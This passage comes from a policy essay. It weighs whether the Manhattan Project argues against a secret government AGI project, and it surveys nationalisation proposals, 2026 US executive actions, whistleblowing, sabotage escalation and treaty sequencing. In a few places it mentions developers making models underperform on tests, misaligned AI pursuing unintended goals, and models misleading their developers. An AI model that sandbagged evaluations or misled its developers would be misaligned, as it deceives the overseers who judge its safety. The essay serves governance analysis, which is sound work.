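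She also wanted a dissent channel that had to resolve objections, not merely record them. A representative could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous. Szilard had no such channel for his petition. Hastings-Woodhouse would protect whistleblowers who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, which is a looser test than the existing "substantial and specific danger" standard.

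Staff would have to report on their models at regular intervals, whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggested copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

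These reports would go to the board, selected executive branch officials, internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team, almost all of them insiders. Congress would be essential to creating the board, but ordinary members would not necessarily learn what the board had decided or why its staff had objected. A future dissenter like Szilard would get a much better hearing inside the project, but voters would not learn what the argument was about.

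Hastings-Woodhouse thought the President might be able to use the Defense Production Act to bring the companies in. This 1950 law lets the executive branch require some companies to accept contracts for national defence. By controlling the supply of computing power, the government might also make it impossible to train advanced AI anywhere else. She noted that lawyers dispute whether the act allows this in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

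### Nationalisation from the left

By 2026 a government takeover also had supporters on the left, who worried more about the AI companies' owners than about China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. Many readers thought he wanted a bailout, perhaps because France paid large sums to the owners of the firms it nationalised in the 1980s. Three days later he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing.

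Secrecy is part of his complaint. Most people cannot see into the laboratories, he wrote, so they have to wonder whether the staff are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. Nationalisation would not necessarily change that, since the public could not see into Oak Ridge or Hanford during the war even though the government owned both.

Ackerman also proposed using the Defense Production Act. In Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he argued that only the state has power on the scale of the AI companies, although those companies are trying to make the state depend on them. The act is attractive because a President could invoke it without a new vote in Congress.

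The law may not reach that far. LawAI, a research institute, points out that the text does not clearly require a company to accept contracts for products it does not ordinarily supply, and that courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. The government has a stronger case under the act when it only wants priority for something a company already sells. The Fifth Amendment would be a further obstacle to taking a company without payment, because it requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Congress could not waive that requirement by statute.

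Company leaders have considered the possibility too. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* (March 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current path, but that close partnership with governments was very important. The week before, a Republican administration's Defense Department had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, the law on which Ackerman relied.

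| Proposal | Who would authorise it? | Who would be told? | How closed would it be? | What would companies do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | The government, with Congress funding it and the Senate confirming key officials | Congress and allied governments | Researchers work at a secure site under constant monitoring | Merge or enter a joint venture, under pressure |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 | Congress | Congress; otherwise unspecified | Unspecified | Work under long contracts |
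| Harris and Harris, 2025 | The executive branch, with money from Congress | The public knows that it exists; a small group knows of major decisions | Research and operations against rivals are secret | Build the AI and share the profits |
| Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | The executive branch, with Congress empowering a board | The board, selected officials, auditors and risk monitors | Risk reports and dissent go through internal channels | Come under direct government control, perhaps through compulsory contracts |
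| Ackerman, 2026 | The President, under the Defense Production Act | He objects that the public cannot see into the laboratories now | He does not argue for secrecy | Pass into public ownership, with no payment to their owners |

### The Genesis Mission

Officials have freely used the Manhattan Project's name for work that doesn't much resemble it. The Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime laboratories, wrote on social media in May 2025 that AI was "the next Manhattan Project". On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission and comparing it to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition".

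Under the order, the department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models in a single platform. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences, test hypotheses and automate experiments in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. The stated goal is faster scientific discovery, and Trump did not set building AGI as one of the tasks. Malmgren (2026), in *AI is Trump’s Manhattan Project*, also connects the mission with a revolution in science and the administration's wish to overturn scientific orthodoxies.

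The mission is also public. The White House published the order, which invites companies and universities to take part, although some of the data and computers are classified or need protection. The order provides no money, so the work depends on what Congress appropriates for the department. Congress did not vote to create the mission, but its members know what it is for and can refuse to fund it. In 1944, most members did not know what the Manhattan Project was for, so they could not make that choice.

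### Closed control without a single project

In June 2026 a new executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

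The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, although a company that needs permission to sell a product can normally read the rules. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that its reasons for concealing this are not entirely clear. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

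On 29 September the administration announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord was voluntary and would in effect have the companies police themselves, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026). Within four months, the government had both forced a company to withdraw its best models and said it preferred not to regulate.

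On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name follows from an order Trump had signed five days earlier to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), so it does not in itself indicate a project to build superintelligence. The force coordinates federal policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. All the members Trump named belong to the executive branch, though he said the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and companies.

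The most secretive episode began that summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

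VandeHei could not establish whether every company had agreed, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had, according to its report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. They said Anthropic had held back since October and Google had almost stopped its cryptography research in November. The request stayed secret until the last days of November, when reporters began to uncover the pauses.

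On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies were restricting customers' ability to look for such weaknesses, but did not announce a pause in their own research.

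Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography, and the agency might get the first look at any significant finding. Clearances are common for private employees on secret government contracts, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. In the 1990s the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs.

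There are good reasons to keep a newly discovered weakness quiet while people repair the affected systems, and the NSA did warn the public in early December. VandeHei considers its approach smart and proactive. Altman said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work should proceed and "who sees what when". But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has its own reasons to want to learn about a weakness before anyone else. Publishing the rules for handling a weakness would also reveal very little, even though publishing the weakness itself would help an attacker.

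Congress voted on none of these 2026 measures. Trump issued the June order, announced the accord and created the task force himself, though the Commerce Department's action drew on export-control powers that Congress had delegated by law. Congress debated and enacted the 1946 rule that made atomic research secret, whereas the cryptography pauses rest, as far as anyone has reported, on an intelligence agency's request and the companies' willingness to comply. Anthropic has promoted a bill that would put some control into a public statute, with terms that voters can read and debate. Ackerman reports that it would let regulators block models that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, a threshold he finds outrageous.

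## Does the Manhattan Project count against a secret AGI project?

The Manhattan Project is strong evidence against hiding an AGI project's purpose and dangers from Congress, but weak evidence against guarding its AI models from theft. Critics of a secret project draw four main arguments from this history: that secrecy keeps out overseers better than it keeps out rivals, that a project outlives the threat that justified it, that insiders' objections do not reach the people in charge, and that the public stops trusting a hidden project.

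### Did secrecy keep out rivals or overseers?

Soviet agents learned about the bomb early. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, records that John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD Committee's findings in September 1941. That was a few weeks before Bush discussed them with Roosevelt, and more than two years before the Speaker of the House heard of the bomb.

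Ord estimates that key ideas leaked two months to two years after each breakthrough, and expects an AI project with security as good as Los Alamos's to leak at a similar rate. He concludes that developers cannot plan to build powerful AI first and work out how to control it afterwards, because a rival would be too close behind to leave them time.

The secrecy itself also revealed information. Soviet scientists realised that the United States was working on a bomb when prominent physicists' names stopped appearing in journals. After the war, they compared two versions of Smyth's book sentence by sentence. American officials had cut a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down, and the cut alerted Soviet readers to the problem. An AGI project could leave similar traces. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests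 that governments look for hidden AI work abroad by tracking experts who have stopped publishing.

Ord's estimate depends on one exceptionally good spy service, which had communist sympathisers inside the Allied programs. He raises this objection himself and answers that a belief in open technology might now motivate leakers as communism did then, but this is a guess. Historians often credit spying with saving the Soviet Union one or two years in building the bomb, and a lead of that length could be worth more in AI, where progress is faster. So security can still be worthwhile despite leaks, but the leaks undermine the idea that keeping Congress out was an important part of it.

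*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* goes further and claims that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies. Groves did worry, in a line the essay quotes, that leaks might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress". The Army also cleared scientists it had doubts about while it turned away Albert Engel. This shows that Groves put speed ahead of security, but not that he cared more about avoiding Congress than about stopping spies.

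The way secrecy increased Groves's own power is better evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how he started out building factories, then took control of research, weapon design and intelligence, and helped plan the bombing and make foreign policy. He could win arguments by pointing out that his opponents did not know what he knew. Even the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that he was withholding intelligence from them. This advantage does not depend on anything specific to bombs, so whoever controlled access to information in an AGI project would also have it in a dispute over how close China was, or whether a new model was safe.

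### What happens when the threat changes?

*Are you really in a race?* argues that the United States has twice raced to build weapons against a rival that was not racing. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942, and Einstein said after the war that he "would have done nothing" if he had known Germany would fail. The Soviet Union decided in 1958 against the missile build-up that Americans feared. For AGI, the essay advises finding out whether the race is real and being wary when officials stress secrecy.

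Ord still thinks it was reasonable to race Germany. Germany's program had political backing before the American one did, and Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. In April 1942, German physicists showed that an experimental reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. The failure was that nobody formally reconsidered the program in 1944, when Allied intelligence learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb.

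The money spent made it harder to reconsider using the bomb. Szilard recalled Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason for using the bomb. Secrecy had made the problem worse, because most members of Congress would learn the cost all at once, and the easiest way to justify it would be a weapon that had ended the war.

The usual argument for an AGI project is that China might otherwise build AGI first, an idea AI companies have done a lot to promote. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, objects that comparisons with the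 Manhattan Project make any limit on the companies look unpatriotic. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) suggests that American and Chinese companies are competing for market share, and that people are mistaking this for a contest between nations that only one can win.

The companies' interest in the idea does not make it false, but it is a good reason for someone independent to check. Outsiders can do this better than they could in 1942, because Chinese companies publish many of their models and anyone can test them. Barnett and Scher point out that such tests have limits, because a developer can make a model perform worse than it is able to. If both governments moved their best work into secret projects, much of this evidence would disappear.

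Rivalry with China, unlike the war with Germany, is also unlikely to end on a particular day. Even Germany's surrender did not prompt a review of the bomb program. An AGI project would therefore need review dates fixed in law.

### Would the public stop trusting it?

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that nothing would deepen public suspicion of AI more than a secret, centralised military project. They cite as a warning nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost the public's trust because people associated it with weapons and feared radiation. ZNetwork's *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* argues more broadly that the original Manhattan Project shows how secrecy breeds fear and undermines democratic institutions.

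In polls from 1945, by contrast, most Americans approved of the bombing and wanted their country to keep the secret of the bomb. Nuclear power ran into trouble decades later, after reactor accidents and rising costs, and Chessen and Martell do not separate the effects of these from those of wartime secrecy. If anything, the precedent suggests that a secret project can be very popular when people believe it has just won a war.

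An AGI project could not count on such a moment. It also would not be revealing something new, since ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. People who already rely on AI would have reason to ask what the government was keeping from them. Chessen and Martell also point out that people adopt technology they trust. Unlike the bomb, AI provides much of its benefit only if ordinary people and businesses choose to use it. This argument is better than their analogy with nuclear power, and it does not rely on the Manhattan Project.

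### How would other countries react?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that China would not wait quietly while the United States built a superintelligence. (Wang is the same executive who had called for America to win the "AI War" less than two months earlier.) They imagine a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily see. If the project succeeded, the United States could dictate terms to China. If the Americans lost control of their AI, China would be in danger too. China would therefore have reason to stop the project in either case, and could escalate step by step:

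1. Spies find out how the project works and how far it has got.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly damage the training of its models.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles strike the data centre.
5. China threatens other American interests.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They doubt that the United States could escape it by putting the computers underground. Such a site could take three to five times as long to build, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

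Nuclear history partly supports their prediction. The Allies sabotaged Germany's supply of heavy water, which its reactor experiments needed, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's bomb program. But the Soviet Union responded to the Manhattan Project by spying on it and building its own bomb, not by attacking Oak Ridge or Hanford. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies for most of the project, and the plants were far beyond the reach of Soviet bombers, whereas hackers can now attack from anywhere. Still, China might decide that copying an American project would be safer than attacking it.

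The argument also counts more against trying to dominate other countries than against secrecy, since China would have just as much to fear from an open project with the same aim. Chessen and Martell prefer the Apollo program as a model because it was public and civilian. Yet they want the United States to achieve "AI dominance", and Apollo was a contest with the Soviet Union.

Secrecy would add another danger, because a government that doesn't know how far its rival has got may assume the worst and act on it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to give each other some view into their data centres. Barnett and Scher likewise doubt that threats of sabotage can keep the peace unless each side can see the other's projects clearly.

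### Reasons to want a government project

The heads of the leading AI companies already hold a great deal of power without being elected. Gibbons compares them with the US President, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic decide whether to release models that other people might use to cause harm on the scale of a nuclear attack, though they cannot themselves kill millions of people in half an hour, as the President can. Voters can remove a President, and Congress can question officials under oath and cut off their funding, but neither has such direct power over a company's chief executive.

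A government project would be an imperfect remedy because it could move these decisions from several executives to one President. Gibbons notes that most Americans are already uncomfortable with one person controlling nuclear weapons. The government can regulate a private company from outside, but it would have to regulate its own project itself. Elected officials are more accountable than executives only when voters and legislators know enough to hold them to account.

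Theft is a stronger reason for security in AI than it was for the bomb. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them gets most of what the developer paid for. Soviet spies had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union still took four years to produce the plutonium and test a weapon. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. Ord's figures on leaks are less discouraging here because they concern ideas, which people carry in their heads, while weights are large files that can be locked away. Barnett and Scher thought in 2025 that AI companies were protecting their technical secrets poorly, and perhaps their weights too.

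A single project might also be more careful about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. It would have no American competitors, could apply the same safeguards to all its work, and could use any lead over other countries to slow down. If the work became too dangerous, the government would have fewer developers to stop. Barnett and Scher accept these advantages in principle but still rate a national project as very dangerous.

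| Risk | Private companies with little government control | US national project |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | High | High |
| Terrorists or others misuse AI | High | Low |
| War between great powers | Medium | High |
| A lasting bad outcome, such as a global dictatorship | Medium | High |

These ratings are the judgements of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development. The institute still rates the risk of losing control as high because it assumes a national project would be in a hurry. A project with a large lead and a strong safety board might do better, though the Manhattan Project did not slow down when its main rival dropped out.

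The wartime project took the risk of igniting the atmosphere seriously. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. A closed group of experts can evidently take a danger seriously even when working to a deadline. But the project's physicists could settle that question by calculation, and nobody can yet do the same for misaligned AI. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control. Without a reliable calculation, it is more important that people who do not share the project's deadline can question its judgement.

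Secrecy can also help governments cooperate. Zaidi and Dafoe cite President Nixon's approach to China and the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians, which hostile publics might have stopped early on. American and Chinese leaders might likewise need to talk privately first about slowing AGI development.

These are good reasons to secure a model's weights, keep some methods confidential and protect delicate negotiations, but not to hide the project's budget, safety tests or staff disagreements from a congressional committee.

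### How different is AI from the bomb?

In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe listed the main differences between AI and nuclear technology. They were assessing plans for international control, but their list also affects the argument about secrecy at home.

| Difference | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI | Effect on the argument about secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | Governments | Mostly private companies | A secret project would have to close work that is already partly open |
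| What outsiders know | Little beyond the basic science | Much more, in many countries | There is less left to hide |
| Economic importance | Uncertain, and confined to a few places | Large and spread across the economy | Secrecy costs more, and more people have a stake |
| Seeing the danger | Fairly easy | Harder, because accidents could be subtle or seem fantastic | Outside experts are more useful |
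| Preventing accidents | Easier, since bombs and power plants do not adapt | Probably harder | Outside experts are more useful |
| Checking on rivals | Tests and missiles are visible, and supplies are easier to control | Harder | Rivals are more likely to guess wrongly |
| Military value | Levels off once a country can always strike back | No obvious limit | The temptation to race or steal is greater |

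They add that the historical setting was different. The bomb arrived at the end of a catastrophic war and destroyed two cities in view of the world, while people may have to govern AI before it has done comparable harm. The American and Soviet systems were less compatible than those of today's great powers, which also know more about each other.

Zaidi and Dafoe are right that AI is hard to check, but Harris and Harris found that the largest data centres use too much power to hide. A rival could therefore see that a project existed without knowing what it had achieved. Congress is debating AI in the open. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Most members of the wartime Congress could not have proposed a ban on the atomic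 bomb because they did not know it was being built.

The comparison can be useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many of their uses of that history did not require the two technologies to be closely alike. Writers can use nuclear history to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, and make radical proposals easier to discuss. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful.

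Hatz found less agreement about secrecy. The researcher Katja Grace judged that Szilard's prewar attempts to keep fission research secret had limited or unclear success, while Ord put more weight on the harm and failures of secrecy, as did Zaidi and Dafoe. The review is biased, however, because Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations about AI. People who think the comparison is worthless had little reason to write one. The review is therefore good evidence of how scholars use the analogy, but not of whether the lessons they draw from it are right.

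Gibbons identifies a difference that favours some secrecy. Governments do not give the public nuclear weapons, whereas AI companies release powerful models to anyone, including people who may want to do harm. This is a good reason to restrict access to a dangerous model, but the public can know that the model exists and who controls it without being able to use it.

The historian Adam Tooze has the more basic objection that AI differs from the Manhattan Project in its political economy. He made this argument in the *Financial Times* in October 2026 and restates it in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*. He argues that speculative finance and the pursuit of enormous fortunes drive today's AI development, and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. He also thinks people choose historical comparisons that console them,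 and so underestimate how new their situation is.

Tooze is right about the money, but this strengthens the lesson that projects can continue after the original reasons for them are gone. The Manhattan Project had enough momentum to continue after Germany dropped out, even though no investors depended on it. An AGI project built with private capital would face pressure from shareholders and lenders as well as officials. His point about consolation applies best to people who cite the Manhattan Project as a model. They remember that it worked but may forget that the United States lost its nuclear monopoly in four years.

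The lesson about oversight also applies to AI, despite its differences from the bomb, because it concerns what happens when one office controls the information. The lesson matters more for AI because AI's dangers are subtler. Congress could understand what an atomic explosion was far more easily than it could judge whether a model was misleading its developers.

### What can AI workers do that the Met Lab could not?

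Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists lost their say in policy before the project had properly begun. According to Ord, Bush told Roosevelt in 1941 that British scientists were advising on how to use the bomb. Roosevelt wanted a small political committee to handle policy in the United States, and Bush told the American scientists not to consider or suggest policy. Ord thinks this was a serious mistake, because the scientists thought harder about the bomb's consequences than the politicians did. He suggests that the government could have asked them for written advice without promising to follow it.

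Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson for AI developers, that scientists have considerable influence and so a heavy responsibility. Their influence is clearest in the years before and after the secret project. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements of graphite, which probably left German scientists relying on heavy water that the Allies could sabotage. After Hiroshima, scientists helped defeat the May-Johnson bill. During the war, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the four physicists on the Scientific Panel did much to determine how the government would use the bomb. The dissenting scientists, such as Szilard and the others who signed his petition, had almost no influence on that decision.

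AI workers have used their freedom to speak, and in much larger numbers than Manhattan Project workers did. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In Chicago and Oak Ridge, 155 people signed petitions in 1945 asking for conditions on the bomb's use, and Truman probably never saw the petitions.

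The employees' message reached the people in charge. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The letter may not have caused this, since Amodei had his own reasons for concern. It also hasn't settled government policy. When Amodei proposed a plan for legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

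Other workers have resigned, including Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported a surge of public attention to the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, kept his job but publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*.

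On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged staff who care about safety to quit. The obvious objection is that the companies would lose their best internal critics. The Manhattan Project does not show which choice is better, because neither staying nor leaving worked for its scientists. Franck stayed and wrote a report that officials set aside, and Rotblat left but could not tell his colleagues why. Coxon and Robinson could explain why they left, so others could learn more from their departures than from Rotblat's.

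A classified project would bring back many of the Met Lab's restrictions.

| Channel | Met Lab, 1945 | AI companies, 2026 | A classified AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object inside the organisation | Yes, though officials could file the papers away | Yes | Yes, and a board could have a duty to answer |
| Sign a public letter | No | Yes | Only on general questions |
| Speak publicly and stay | No | Sometimes | Hardly, on anything specific |
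| Resign and say why | No | Yes, within confidentiality rules | Yes, but without the secret evidence |
| Go to Congress | Not before Hiroshima | Yes | Probably only to members with clearances |
| Join a competitor | Hardly | Yes | No, if the project absorbs the others |

Today's channels also have gaps. Employees may have signed agreements to protect their companies' trade secrets. The pauses in cryptography research stayed hidden until reporters uncovered them, and the NSA has considered requiring clearances for some of that work. On certain subjects, AI workers are already in a position closer to that of the Met Lab staff than the open letter suggests.

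Skilled AI researchers are scarce, as physicists were in the 1940s, so they can still put pressure on employers by leaving. That pressure would weaken if one government project controlled most of the computing power, and it will weaken anyway as AI systems do more of the research.

A former employee of a classified project could still say, as Coxon did, that AI might cause human extinction. But the warning is much easier to dismiss when the speaker cannot describe a failed safety test or name the decision that led them to resign. Congress could give staff a legal right to take such evidence directly to a committee, without permission from the managers they are accusing.

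## Could a country leading in AI make a more credible offer than the Baruch Plan?

A country leading in AI could make a more credible offer than the United States did in 1946 if it gave something up at the same time as its rivals and made the offer while its lead was still small. The United States already had the bomb when it asked the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own program before the Americans dismantled any of their bombs. The LessWrong forum essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* calls what Moscow would have received in return "a pinky promise".

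An offer is credible if the other side has good reason to expect the country making it to keep its word, even when that country would gain by breaking it. Governments can rarely prove their good intentions, so credibility depends largely on what each side hands over, in what order, and whether it can take those things back.

### Who gives up what, and when

Imagine that two countries, a leader and a follower, want to stop training more powerful AI. The leader is six months ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would need about that long to catch up if the United States paused alone. The other numbers are invented. The leader has twice as many AI chips as the follower, a country that stops for a month falls a month behind, and inspectors take two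 months to discover cheating.

If the two countries follow roughly the order of 1946, the follower takes nearly all the risk.

| Step | Follower gives up | Leader gives up | If the leader breaks the deal | If the follower breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The follower declares its data centres | The secrecy of its sites | Nothing | The leader knows what to sabotage, and the follower cannot take the information back | The leader has lost nothing |
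| 2. The follower stops training for six months while inspectors check its sites | Six months of progress | Nothing | The follower is twelve months behind instead of six | The leader is still six months ahead |
| 3. The leader stops training and admits inspectors | Further progress | Further progress and the secrecy of its sites | The gap grows from twelve months to fourteen | The gap shrinks from twelve months to ten |

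By the time the leader risks anything, its lead has doubled. The countries could instead match their concessions.

| Step | Follower gives up | Leader gives up | If the leader breaks the deal | If the follower breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both declare their data centres in matching batches | The secrecy of one batch at a time | The same | The follower has exposed one batch for nothing | The leader has exposed one batch for nothing |
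| 2. The leader moves half its chips to monitored sites in neutral countries | Nothing more | Its advantage in chips | The follower sees the chips leave and is no worse off than before | The leader has only as many chips as its rival until it gets the rest back |
| 3. Both stop large training runs on the same day | Further progress | Further progress | The gap grows from six months to eight | The gap shrinks from six months to four |

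The second step matters because a simultaneous stop would keep the follower six months behind for as long as the agreement lasted, even if nobody cheated. To make the bargain equal, the leader has to offer something beyond stopping.

Small steps work as long as neither government can gain more by cheating once than it expects to gain from the rest of the agreement. They would fail if two months of hidden training could produce a decisive advantage, such as an AI that rapidly improved itself. The countries would then need to detect cheating faster or stop AI development earlier, when it was further from that point.

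### A draft agreement that starts small

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the most detailed current proposal for such an agreement. They would limit the number of arithmetic operations that anyone could use to train a model:

- Below 10²² operations, developers would need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the authorities would have to approve and monitor the training.
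- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, so the limit would have forbidden a run that size from the start.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed in low-precision arithmetic, they would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

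The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each could use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. This answers one of Moscow's objections to the Baruch Plan, because China would not have to trust a body full of American allies. But if either member could veto decisions, one that cheated could veto its own punishment. The other country's real protection would then be its ability to resume training or disrupt the cheat's data centres. Baruch's critics made a similar point about the atomic bomb.

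Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept all this, so they proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement. That is a better start than Baruch's because neither country would have to risk much at first by trusting the other.

They also count the loss of America's technological lead among the costs. China might doubt that the United States was losing so much, because the agreement would let people keep using existing models, the best of which are American. A ban on further training could preserve that advantage for years.

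Better algorithms would undermine the limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after two years a training run of about 1.1 × 10²³ operations could match one that had needed 10²⁴. They would therefore also ban research that produces such improvements, and verify compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which makes verification conceivable, though it would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

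Their scheme would also leave the chips in place, so a country that withdrew could resume quickly. Scher and colleagues considered having countries dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, after which rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose the weaker version because it would keep current AI services running and seemed easier for governments to accept.

### Terms that freeze a lead

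*Insights from nuclear history for AI governance*, a 2025 study by Boudreaux and other researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argues that unequal terms were a major reason the Baruch Plan failed. According to Hatz's summary, the researchers say Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and in their view no country should expect a rival to find such terms fair. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

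Stalin would probably have refused fairer terms too, so Boudreaux and his co-authors may put too much weight on fairness in explaining 1946. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also complicates their lesson, because most of the world signed it even though it let five countries keep their bombs while the others promised not to build any. Weaker countries will sometimes accept a locked-in disadvantage if they get something in return, but a rival that believes it can catch up, as China does in AI, has much less reason to.

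In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a plan that would give rivals a share in the leading project instead of asking them to stop. One or more companies would build AGI under government regulation, and people and governments anywhere could buy shares, with each country perhaps limited to 20 percent. The United States would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

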